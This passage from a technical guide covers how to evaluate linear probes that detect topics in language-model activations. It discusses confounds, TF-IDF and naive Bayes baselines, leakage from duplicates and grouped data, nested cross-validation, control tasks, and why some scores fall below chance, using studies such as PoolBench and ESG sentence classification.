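Genre differs between the medical texts and the negatives when the easiest medical texts to collect are of one kind, such as research abstracts, and the negatives are a mixture of stories, reviews and news. Genre is a likely confound because averaged activations carry so much information about it. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same kind of vector as a topic probe to classify genre, and their Mistral-7B probes reached F1 scores of 0.98 on generated text and 0.71 on web pages.

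Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues generated texts by having Mistral answer 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo split the answers into chunks and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people then removed the mislabelled chunks. The web pages came from CORE, an existing corpus of online texts, and the researchers merged its detailed categories into eight. They suggest that one reason for the lower score is that these categories overlap more.

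As a control, they trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. They argue that if the probes do better on the real model, they are relying on true representations rather than spurious correlations. The control shows that training made the categories easier to decode, but it can't rule out confounds, because training makes those easier to decode too. If the instructional texts were mostly about cooking and the stories mostly about inventors, a genre probe could succeed by detecting topic. It would also beat the random-weight control, because topic is much easier to decode from trained models than from untrained ones, as the *Deep de Finetti* experiments found with GPT-2.

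The study would have benefited from a word-count baseline. Curly brackets and semicolons identify most computer code, and "once upon a time" identifies some stories, so a high score on five such different categories may not require much from a language model.

### Source, format and length

Source becomes a confound when the classes come from different websites or publishers. The medical passages might then share a copyright notice, a citation style or British spelling. If at least one source supplies both classes, the researcher can compute the AUROC within that source. Otherwise she needs new data, because no analysis of the existing passages can separate source from topic. Token heatmaps can still show signs of the problem, such as a high score on "All rights reserved".

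The probe may respond to format, which includes headings, bullet points, tables, reference lists and leftover web code. For example, patient leaflets often list side effects as bullet points, while the non-medical examples may be plain paragraphs. To test for this, the researcher can strip the formatting from the held-out passages and measure how much the scores change, or format some recipes like leaflets and check whether the probe classifies them as medical.

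A probe for medical text may respond to length if the medical passages are whole abstracts and the others are short posts. Ranking the held-out passages by length alone and computing the AUROC shows how much a probe could gain from length. Cutting every passage to the same number of tokens removes this difference but can introduce another. If abstracts remain complete and long articles lose their endings, only the medical passages will contain conclusions.

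### The style of a text generator

Language models now write many training sets for probes. If a model writes the medical passages and the non-medical ones come from the web, the probe may learn to detect machine-written text. Using one model for both classes removes that difference but can leave subtler ones. For example, a request for "a passage about medicine" may produce tidy explanations, while a request for passages about anything else may produce more stories.

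The researcher can test whether a probe for medical text also detects model-generated writing by having the model write 100 passages about other subjects, such as gardening and tax. If these score higher than human-written passages on the same subjects, the probe is responding partly to whether a model wrote the text. She can also compare the probe's scores on human-written and generated medical passages. Much lower scores for the human-written ones would point to the same problem, although human writing may also be less clearly about a single subject.

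### Counting words as a baseline

Unlike the other properties, vocabulary is legitimate evidence of topic. It is also the easiest to use, so a topic probe should always be compared with a classifier that uses only vocabulary.

The usual baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features (term frequency times inverse document frequency). Each passage becomes a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. In the basic version, the number for word v is

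count of v in the passage × log(N / Nᵥ)

where N is the number of training passages and Nᵥ is how many of them contain v. If "the" occurs in all 1,400 passages, its factor is log 1 = 0. If "patient" occurs in 350, its factor is log 4, or about 1.39. Many versions count pairs of adjacent words as well, so "blood pressure" gets its own number. Naive Bayes, another common baseline, estimates how much more often each word occurs in one class than in the other and adds up the log ratios, as in the earlier example with "patient" and "market".

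The baseline's weights also show how the medical passages differ from the rest, because each weight belongs to a word. If the 50 words with the highest weights include "diagnosis", "dose" and "symptoms", the passages differ in subject matter. If they include "et", "al" and "methods", the baseline is separating journal articles from other genres, and a probe trained on the same passages can learn to do the same instead of detecting the topic.

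A probe can outperform a word-count classifier even without using context, because similar words have similar layer-0 vectors. A probe trained on texts containing "nurse" may also respond to "midwife", while a word-count classifier treats the two words as unrelated. A probe on averaged layer-0 vectors has this advantage but no context, so it is a useful second baseline. Such a probe reached 87% for ambition in the study by Abdelwahab and colleagues.

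*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both baselines for sorting descriptions into ten emotions, where guessing gives 10%. TF-IDF reached 54.6%, a probe on the layer-0 vectors reached 54.5%, and a probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. A control with shuffled training labels scored 10.6%. So word identity accounts for most of the probe's success, and the layers after layer 0 add about nine points. A reader who saw only the layer-11 and control scores could easily credit the whole difference to the model's grasp of emotion.

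A probe can beat a word-count baseline by using format or passage length, without detecting the topic any better. Common word-counting software discards punctuation, capital letters and line breaks, and usually scales each passage's counts to the same overall size. A baseline that counts short sequences of characters, including punctuation and line breaks, captures some of the missing information.

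A weak baseline also makes the probe look better than it is. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tried several word-count classifiers and kept the best, which combined TF-IDF with a support vector machine (another linear classifier). This classifier did significantly worse than the paper's attention probe on the evaluation datasets, though both were trained on the same synthetic examples.

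### Company reports and news sentences

Hazenoot and colleagues' study of company reports and news has unusually complete baselines. It covers environmental, social and governance matters, which investors call pillars. Each pillar has 2,000 sentences with human labels. Of these, 1,000 are shared by all three pillars, 500 contain keywords for the pillar, 250 come from the same domain without a keyword filter, and 250 are general. The keyword sentences make the task harder for a word counter, since some contain the pillar's keywords but are about something else.

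The probes used four frozen models: Gemma-4-31B-it, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-3 (8B and 14B). For each model, the researchers tried using the last token's activations, the mean across tokens and the maximum in each dimension. They fitted a separate linear classifier at every layer except the earliest, then combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression. The table gives accuracies. The first row is the highest among the four models in the study's main comparison, and the last is the accuracy of always answering "no".

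| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.3% |
| Embedding model with logistic regression | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| 25 LDA topics with logistic regression | 77.7% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| List of 16 keywords | 77.1% | 67.0% | 74.1% |
| Always "no" | 67.1% | 59.8% | 73.1% |

The probe is more accurate than TF-IDF by 6.8 points on environmental sentences, 5.7 on social ones and 0.7 on governance ones. The best probe avoids 58% of TF-IDF's errors on environmental sentences but only about 5% on governance ones. The governance difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the probe's accuracy, about ±1.5 points.

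Accuracy slightly understates what the activations add for governance. The probes ranked sentences somewhat better than TF-IDF, with an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.913 compared with 0.894. The gap is still small, and limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain it, because classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned for governance reached 89.7% accuracy, four points above TF-IDF. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained less text about governance than about the environment. Noisier labels may also contribute, since all three annotators agreed on 87% of governance sentences, compared with 90% of environmental and 92% of social ones.

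A word-count baseline does much more than search for obvious terms. For governance, the keyword list found only 7% of the positive sentences, while the TF-IDF word-count baseline found 61%. Beating a short keyword list is therefore little evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

The probes also had an advantage over TF-IDF because the language models received each sentence inside a prompt that named the pillar and often defined it. Hazenoot and colleagues tested seven prompts for governance with three of the models, training on 1,000 sentences and testing on 500. Last-token probes scored 82.6% to 83.4% when the models received only the sentence, compared with 85.8% to 87.8% with the best prompt for each model. TF-IDF scored 85.6%, higher than the sentence-only probes, but it had 1,600 training sentences in each round and a different test procedure.

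Mean pooling was much less sensitive to the prompt. Its accuracy varied by 0.6 to 2.4 points across the seven prompts, compared with 3.2 to 4.8 for the last token. This is probably because, when the question comes after the sentence, the last token can attend to it but the sentence's own tokens can't. Mean pooling also lost little accuracy overall. For social sentences, it reached 91.1% to 91.7% across the four models, within about a point of the best result and well above TF-IDF.

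Activations may be most useful when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled sentences, the environmental probes scored 89.5% to 93.2%, higher than TF-IDF with 1,600. The governance probes scored 79.5% to 82.5% with 100 labels, below TF-IDF's full result.

### An embedding model does about as well

The embedding model in the table, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, was trained to turn a text directly into one vector. A logistic regression on its vectors was within a point of the best probe for environmental and social sentences. For governance, it had lower accuracy than TF-IDF but the highest AUROC of any method, 0.918. The low accuracy probably comes from the cut-off. Hazenoot and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight when fitting this classifier, so it labelled more sentences as governance. It found 83% of the governance sentences but also produced more false alarms.

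A standard text-embedding model also achieved most of the probes' improvement over counting words. Someone who only wants to sort documents could use the embedding model, which needs no choice of layer or pooling rule. A probe makes more sense when the language model is already processing the text for another reason, since getting its activations then takes almost no extra computation.

### Mixed paragraphs

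Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether a probe's score reflects how much of a text is about the pillar. They built ten-sentence paragraphs in which k sentences were about the pillar, with 30 paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10. Across the models and pillars, the rank correlation between k and the score was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, and 0.61 to 0.89 with whichever pooling rule had worked best on single sentences. When they left out the paragraphs that were entirely on or off topic, the correlation with mean pooling was still 0.76 to 0.91.

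This is expected because mean pooling averages the scores of all the tokens, unlike using the last token or the maximum.

The result is good evidence that a mean-pooled score can measure how much of a paragraph is about a topic, at least when the paragraph is made of unrelated sentences. It doesn't show that the score measures anything deeper than vocabulary, because the share of topical words in a paragraph would also rise with k, and the study compared probes only with another way of finding directions in activations.

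These tests all used single sentences or short paragraphs. A passage of 300 to 500 tokens gives TF-IDF much more evidence than a sentence does, so the gap between it and the probe may well be smaller in the medicine example.

### When naive Bayes almost matches the probe

Many researchers have trained probes that detect harmful requests to language models with close to 100% accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; *Findings of ACL* 2026) investigated what such probes respond to. Their probes detected harmfulness from the last token's activation at the last layer, but the same method of investigation applies equally to topic probes.

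Each experiment paired a collection of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench, with a collection of ordinary ones, such as Alpaca. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts. A naive Bayes classifier using single words and word pairs was 84% to 100% accurate, and more than 95% in most cases. Because the harmful and ordinary prompts came from different collections, they could also differ in many ways unrelated to harm.

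At the first layer, the last token's activation contains little context, yet probes on it already reached 94% to 98%. This also suggests that the probes respond to something besides topic. A difference in how the prompts end, such as a question mark in one collection and a full stop in the other, might be enough to produce these scores.

Two classifiers can score similarly while relying on different evidence, so Wang and colleagues tested the probes on altered prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words and keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still marked 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased them in a different style, the probes correctly marked 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes therefore responded largely to the form of the request. They also responded to alarming words, and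 wrongly marked as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts that contained them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so the information the probes missed was available in the models. The training data explain the failure better than any limit of the activations. They contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training did little to stop the probes from relying on phrasing. A medicine probe whose only medical training texts were patient leaflets could similarly mistake a washing machine leaflet for a medical text.

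### Where activations add most

How much activations improve on TF-IDF depends heavily on the property being detected. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) studied whether probes trained on one model can be moved to another without new labels, and compared them with TF-IDF. The probes used the last token's activation, three quarters of the way through each model. In the AUROC scores below, the second column is for probes tested on Qwen-2.5-7B, the model they were trained on, and the last two are for the same probes after the move.

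| Property | TF-IDF | Same model | Moved to Qwen-2.5-3B | Moved to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Content that breaks moderation rules | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to bypass a model's safety rules) | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |

Activations helped most with sentiment. Lee and Kondor point out that sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad", which a word counter is likely to misread. For jailbreaking, TF-IDF beat even the probe applied to its original model. Every jailbreaking prompt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most predictive words in TF-IDF.

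Topic is probably more like jailbreaking than sentiment in this respect, because negation rarely changes what a text is about. "The patient does not have diabetes" is as much about medicine as "the patient has diabetes".

Lee and Kondor also removed from the test set every text that contained one of the 50 most predictive words. For toxicity, the AUROC of TF-IDF fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while that of the probe moved to Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 0.951 to 0.969. For sentiment, TF-IDF fell from 0.845 to 0.702 and the moved probe from 0.966 to 0.944. The test is somewhat unfair to TF-IDF because it removes texts with the words TF-IDF relied on, not those the probe relied on, but it does show that the probe could use other evidence. When they instead matched the vocabulary of the two classes, the moved probe still outperformed TF-IDF, by 0.146 for toxicity and 0.138 for sentiment.

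They emphasise that the moved probes need no labels for the new model, while TF-IDF with 25 labels reached only 0.668 on toxicity and 0.542 on sentiment. But the probes had already been trained on a full set of labels in the first model, so a fair baseline would be a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same labelled passages. That classifier would not need to be moved, because its input is the text itself.

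### When relying on vocabulary is an error

Whether a property counts as a confound depends on what the probe is for. In studies of grammar and idiom, topic can be the confound. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) measures a probe's reliance on topic by comparing its scores on topics from its training data with its scores on new ones. A large drop on the new topics means the probe was relying on topic.

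Relying on vocabulary is not in itself a fault in a topic probe. A passage about medicine contains words like "diagnosis" and "dose" because of its subject, and latent Dirichlet allocation even defines a topic by its word probabilities. A probe that ignored such words would discard the best evidence of topic. If a probe only matches the accuracy of TF-IDF, its answers aren't wrong for that reason, but TF-IDF needs less computation and would be enough for sorting passages.

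A probe makes an error when it relies on words whose link to the label comes from the choice of passages. "Diagnosis" would still suggest medicine in a newspaper, a novel or an email. "Received 12 March, accepted 4 June" suggests a journal article, and suggests medicine only if all the journal articles in the collection are medical. Relying on the pronouns in the nurse and professor biographies is the same kind of error.

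A probe also makes an error if it marks a passage as belonging to a topic because of its words when the passage is about something else. The drug company's earnings report discussed earlier is full of medical terms, but its subject is revenue. A probe that only adds up evidence from individual words will mark it as medical. Including such reports among the training negatives encourages the probe to give weight to features that distinguish them from medical texts. These features may be other words, such as "quarter" and "margin", or may depend on context.

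The opposite failure occurs when a passage has the topic without the usual words. A diary entry about cancer might describe finding a lump, waiting for a phone call and being afraid to tell the children. Few of those words would have high weights in a classifier trained on journal abstracts. A language model can combine these details, so its activations could improve detection a great deal on such passages even if the average gain over the whole collection is under one point.

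Claiming that a model represents medicine as a concept requires evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary. If the probe and the TF-IDF classifier make the same mistakes on earnings reports and diary entries, the probe's success is no evidence that the model represents more than the words in the text. To look for a difference, a researcher can list the held-out passages that TF-IDF gets wrong and check how many the probe gets right. She should also read those passages, since some will count as errors only because a person mislabeled them.

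## Testing on held-out passages from the same collection

If the passages are independent of one another, randomly splitting the 2,000 passages in the medicine example into training and test sets gives a fair estimate of how well the probe would do on more passages from the same collection. The split can't reveal confounds such as source or genre, because they correlate with the label in the same way in both sets.

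The score can be too high even as an estimate of how well the probe performs on the same collection. Information about the test passages can reach the probe during training, which researchers call leakage. The researcher can also inflate the score by using the test passages to choose the best of several probes.

### Duplicates

If a passage is in both the training and test sets, the probe can classify it correctly by having memorised it. When Agarwal audited *PoolBench*, she removed 87 passages whose text occurred in both sets, along with 329 duplicates within classes.

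The 87 shared passages probably had little effect on overall accuracy. Agarwal planned a test set of 600 passages for each of 17 concepts, or 10,200 in all, so the shared passages made up less than 1%. If a probe classified all of them correctly and 75% of the others, they would raise its accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The effect on a single concept could be larger if most of the shared passages belonged to it.

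The shared passages also did not affect the benchmark's main scores, which come from cross-validation on five parts, or folds, of the training set. Duplicates within the training set were a greater risk, because random assignment puts two copies of a passage in different folds four times out of five.

Agarwal found the copies by comparing MD5 codes computed from the exact text. Changing a single character changes the code, so the audit would miss two copies of a news story with different date lines. Researchers can find such near-copies by checking passages for shared word sequences, then delete them or keep them in the same fold.

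### Passages with a common origin

Suppose the 2,000 passages come from 200 books, ten from each, and every book is either entirely about medicine or not about it at all. A random split puts passages from nearly every book in both the training and test sets. The probe can then learn each book's names, places and writing habits and use them to predict the labels of that book's test passages. Its score measures accuracy on new passages from books it has mostly seen in training. To estimate its accuracy on other books, the researcher needs a grouped split, which keeps all the passages from one book in the same set.

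Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the effect with mean-pooled probes that detect a model's wrong answers to questions about company filings. On one of the two datasets, which has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, splitting by question instead of by document raised AUROC by up to 0.03.

Grouping also widens the margin of error. If the probe's errors on passages from the same book have a correlation of 0.5, then 600 test passages from 60 books count as about 109 independent ones. The standard error of an 80% accuracy rises from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Wang allowed for this by resampling whole documents when estimating uncertainty.

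Machine-written passages have a common origin if they share a prompt or a template. If a model wrote 20 passages from each of 100 prompts, the researcher should split the data by prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) goes slightly further and puts all prompts with the same intent in one fold, even if their wording differs. Matched pairs should also stay together. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) cross-validated on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic and kept both members of each pair in one fold.

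### Calculations done before the split

Information from the test passages can leak into training even when the training and test passages don't overlap. Many procedures rescale the columns of the data or select the most useful ones before fitting the classifier, and these steps cause leakage if they use all the passages.

Selecting columns is the more dangerous step because it uses the labels. Suppose the labels of 1,400 passages are assigned by coin toss and the 4,096 columns are independent random numbers, so there is nothing to detect. A researcher selects the 100 columns whose class averages differ most across all 1,400 passages, then cross-validates a difference of means on those columns. The expected AUROC is about 0.80, because the selection used both the training and test folds, and the chance differences in the selected columns therefore tend to have the same direction in both.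 If she instead selects the columns separately for each split, using only the training folds, the expected AUROC is 0.5.

Rescaling each column by its mean and standard deviation uses no labels and usually does much less harm, but more complex adjustments can do a lot of harm. For *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), researchers tried to predict patients' responses to cancer treatment from data collected by several groups. In an early analysis, they corrected for differences between the groups' data before cross-validation and got an AUROC of 0.995. They recognised this as leakage, discarded the result and fitted every such step on the training folds alone.

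Nested cross-validation extends this rule to the choice of layer and penalty strength. For the medicine probe, it works as follows:

1. Divide the documents into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, run a second, inner cross-validation for every combination of layer and penalty strength, and choose the best.
3. Fit the probe with that combination on all four folds, including any rescaling, and score it once on the fold set aside.
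4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

With 33 layers and five penalty strengths, this requires fitting 4,130 small classifiers, but the language model processes each passage only once. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure, not one probe. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) combines nesting with grouping. It keeps all runs of the same model on the same task in one fold, and fits preprocessing and chooses settings only within the inner training folds.

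### Choosing the best layer on the test passages

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% and the test set has 100 passages. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. Now suppose that 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80% and the researcher reports the best test score among them. The largest of 32 independent normal variables is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported accuracy will be about 8 points too high. Trying three pooling rules and five penalty strengths at every layer gives 480 combinations, and the expected excess rises to about 12 points.

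Errors at different layers are not independent, because the probes see the same passages and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the errors at every pair of layers have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 8 points to 2.6. A larger test set also reduces the excess. With 600 passages and 32 layers, it is 3.4 points if the errors are independent and 1.1 if their correlation is 0.9.

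*From Encoding to Generation* uses a simpler alternative to nested cross-validation. The researchers set aside 20% of their 4,000 emotional descriptions, chose among 29 levels of the model by cross-validation on the rest, and tested the chosen probe once. Its accuracy was 65.6% in cross-validation and 63.6% on the test set. Choosing the best-scoring level may have caused some of the drop, but the test score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so chance alone could explain the difference.

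In *PoolBench*, Agarwal used the same training passages to choose each model's layer and to report its scores. This should inflate the scores very little, by about 0.004 at most, because she compared only three layers and averaged over 17 concepts. She could have avoided the inflation by reporting scores on the test passages, which she used only for auxiliary checks.

The spread of scores across folds gives a poor estimate of the margin of error. In five-fold cross-validation, any two probes share three quarters of their training passages, so their scores are not independent. *Validating the Validation* (2019) simulated cross-validation 1,000 times with 300 training examples and found that the usual error bars were often too narrow.

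### Control tasks

A control task replaces the real labels or the real model with something that should make the task harder or impossible, then repeats the experiment. The simplest version shuffles the labels among passages. The held-out AUROC should then be about 0.5, as Wang found. A clearly higher score suggests that the procedure leaks label information, for example by using all the labels, including those of the test passages, to select columns. Shuffling can also expose selection on the test set. With 100 test passages, the best of 32 independent probes on shuffled labels would average about 60% accuracy instead of 50%.

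Shuffling labels passage by passage can't expose duplicates or shared documents, because it gives passages from the same book unrelated labels, so recognising the book doesn't help the probe. To check for this leak, the researcher can give each book one random label. If the probe then scores above 0.5, it is recognising books across the split.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a similar control for single words. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags follow no rule of language, so the probe has to memorise them one by one. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

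| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task, but 21.6 points better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech and made memorising much harder. Training on fewer sentences had a similar effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not reliably help.

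Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both the real tags and the random ones.

A topic probe has only one output and therefore one direction, so a researcher can't limit it by shrinking its hidden layer. The researcher can instead use a stronger penalty, train on fewer passages, or project the passage vectors onto their main directions of variation.

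Another possible explanation for a probe's score is that the architecture and input tokens are enough to produce it. Researchers can test this by probing a model with random weights. Wang's probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79, while a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625 on a pilot set of 800 questions. Wang therefore uses about 0.63 rather than 0.5 as the baseline, which puts the gain from training the language model at roughly 0.10 to 0.16. Probes on layer-0 vectors scored 0.62 to 0.67, close to the random-weight result. *Deep de Finetti* used an untrained GPT-2 for the same purpose when probing for topic.

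### A confound that passes every control

Suppose all the medical passages come from journals and all the others from newspapers, and the probe detects nothing but journal prose. The folds keep documents whole, and the researcher runs all four controls:

| Control | What it can exclude | Likely result for the journal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled passage labels | Leakage through the procedure | AUROC of about 0.5 |
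| One random label per document | Recognising documents across the split | AUROC of about 0.5 |
| Random-weight model | A score that needs no trained model | Lower than with the trained model |
| Fewer probe parameters | A score that depends on a very flexible probe | Little change |

A probe that detects medicine would give the same results on these tests as one that detects journal prose. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both source and topic, so it can't show which of them the probe used. Training the language model makes both journal prose and medicine easier to detect, and one direction may be enough for either. The probe that Marks and colleagues trained on male professors and female nurses would probably pass these tests too, although it sorted most female professors and male nurses by gender.

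*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far, then, in describing high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. High selectivity is evidence that the probe didn't memorise arbitrary labels, but the probe may still have found a different property that accompanies the target.

Researchers can control for a confound they have already identified. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning, copied into another run, would lead to a correct answer. States from earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position a single random label. A second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the link between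 position and success but removed any other link between the states and success. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used more than position.

The equivalent control for the medicine probe shuffles the labels within each source. If journals and newspapers both supply some medical passages, a large gap between the real and control scores means that source alone can't explain the result. If all the medical passages come from journals and all the others from newspapers, shuffling within sources leaves every label the same, and the identical scores show that topic and source are confounded.

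### Whether the probe reads the concept or learns it

Hewitt and Liang's controls address an old doubt about probing, that a probe's success may show only what the probe itself learned. If the activations preserve everything in the text, a flexible enough classifier with enough labelled examples can learn any task from them, even if the language model has done little more than pass on the words.

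Critics have questioned whether a probe's skill at predicting random tags shows how well it can learn a real linguistic rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words.

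The control's result also depends on what information the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to extract information from the model. The method scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain any information about random tags. That assumption fails because activations contain word identity, which is enough to predict the tags.

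*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels by counting the bits needed to send all 1,400 of them to someone who already has the passage vectors. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. With a probe, the sender transmits the first 50 labels at one bit each, and both sides train the same probe on them. After that, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and both sides retrain as more labels arrive. If the probe gives every later label a probability of 0.95, each takes 0.074 bits and the total is about 150. A probe that gives each label a probability of 0.5 until it has seen 1,000 of them, and 0.95 afterwards, needs about 1,030 bits, although the two probes end up equally accurate.

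Whether a probe reads the topic from the activations or learns it from the labels is probably a matter of degree. Every topic probe learns something from its labels, even if it is only which direction corresponds to medicine. If it needs far fewer labels than a classifier on word counts or layer-0 vectors to reach the same accuracy, more of its ability to identify the topic comes from the language model. Hazenoot and colleagues found some evidence of this for environmental sentences, where probes trained on 100 labels beat a word-count classifier trained on 1,600.

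### How a score can fall below chance

A probe that has learned nothing useful should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but cross-validation can push the score lower. In an extreme case, each test set is a single passage, and the classifier ignores the text and always predicts the share of positives in its training data. With 700 passages per class, it predicts 699/1,399 when the held-out passage is positive and 700/1,399 when it is negative. Every positive therefore scores slightly below every negative, and the AUROC over all passages is 0. The immunotherapy researchers warn about this bias in their own results from leaving out one patient at a time.

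*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so both conditions average 15. If a run with A = 10 and B = 20 is held out for testing, A averages 16.7 in the other three runs and B averages 13.3. A classifier trained on those three runs learns that high values mean A, and it gets both test trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

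The order of the trials was balanced over the whole experiment, so any imbalance in the removed run left the opposite imbalance in the remaining runs. Balancing such properties within each training and test set prevents this. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* does this when decoding the angle between head and body from the activity of neurons, to avoid scores well below chance.

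Text collections can have the same problem. Suppose a collection has five true and five false statements about India, and a random split puts four of the true ones and three of the false ones in the training set. The test set then has one true statement and two false ones, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth will tend to misclassify the test statements about India. Truth probes on LLaMA-2-13B have fallen below 50% accuracy, and an imbalance of this kind is a likely reason.

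### PoolBench's scores of 0.39 to 0.41

Four *PoolBench* concepts have average AUROCs well below 0.5: causation (0.389), hedging (0.405), contrast (0.408) and legal formality (0.412). Agarwal attributes these scores to limits of representation, meaning that the activations at the chosen layer don't contain the concept in a usable form. But missing information would produce a score of 0.5. Reversing a probe's answers would turn an AUROC of 0.39 into 0.61, so the probe has picked up something that correlates with the wrong label.

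This may be because Agarwal made each negative for these concepts by rewriting a positive passage. A probe that has memorised one passage in a matched pair tends to mislabel the other. If she assigned passages to the five folds at random, each test passage had an 80% chance of having its counterpart in the training folds.

To estimate roughly how large the effect is, suppose that twins have identical vectors, so there is no trace of the concept, and that the vectors vary equally in d independent directions. With 700 pairs and five random folds, a difference of means has an expected AUROC of about 0.41 if d is 10 and 0.23 if d is 100. Keeping each pair in the same fold brings it back to 0.5. A weak trace of the concept would raise the score in the random folds, so a score of 0.39 is consistent with either a weak trace or none.

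Agarwal gives the size of the folds, about 140 passages per class, but no rule for keeping pairs together, so this explanation remains an inference. Several of her results support it:

- All five of the hardest concepts, including negation, come from the seven with rewritten negatives. The ten concepts with independently chosen negatives all averaged above 0.70.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's activation scored 0.499 for causation and 0.507 for hedging. This vector is practically the same in every passage, so it can't identify a twin, and it gives the score one would expect when information is truly absent.
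- A small neural network did worse than the linear probe on all five concepts, by 0.008 to 0.18. Agarwal attributes this to overfitting, and a probe that memorises more would also copy more labels from twins.

Other results are less clear. Frustration also has rewritten negatives, yet mean pooling scored 0.87 on it in Llama-3.1-8B. Angry wording may affect the average enough to outweigh a passage's similarity to its twin. For conditional statements in the same model, the average over all tokens scored 0.42, while the average over the last four scored 0.75. The activations at the end of the passage evidently contained usable information, either about the concept or about how the passages had been rewritten, so the full average did not score low because the model failed to represent that information. For causation, the average over the last eight tokens still scored only 0.38.

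Agarwal also points to a reference method that weights tokens by their influence on the model, which scored about 0.40 to 0.45 on the hardest concepts. If she tested it on the same folds, twins would have affected it too. Repeating the cross-validation with both members of each pair in one fold would test her conclusion about these concepts. The test would need little computation, because she has released the activations and computing all the original probe scores took about four GPU-hours. Her conclusion could still be right if the scores rise only to about 0.5, but scores well above that would mean the activations did contain the concepts.

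## Testing on new sources and on matched wording

On held-out passages from the training collection, a probe that detects journal prose can score as well as one that detects medicine. Two harder tests can distinguish these probes. In a cross-source test, the probe is trained on some sources and tested on others. In a matched-wording test, the vocabulary or the subject stays fixed while the label changes.

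### From journals to patient forums

A cross-source test needs both positive and negative examples from each source. The researcher might train the medicine probe on 700 passages from medical journals and 700 from physics, law and economics journals, then test it on 300 posts from patient forums and 300 from forums about cooking, cars and travel. If the negative test examples were newspaper articles instead, differences between forum posts and news prose could raise or lower the probe's score.

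The journal probe's AUROC on forum posts is hard to interpret alone, because forum posts may be harder to classify. The researcher can train a second probe on some forum posts and test it on others. If the second probe does well and the journal probe does badly, the activations contain information about the topic, but the journal probe has learned a direction that works poorly on forum posts. Comparing the journal probe with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same journals shows whether activations transfer to forum posts better than word frequencies do.

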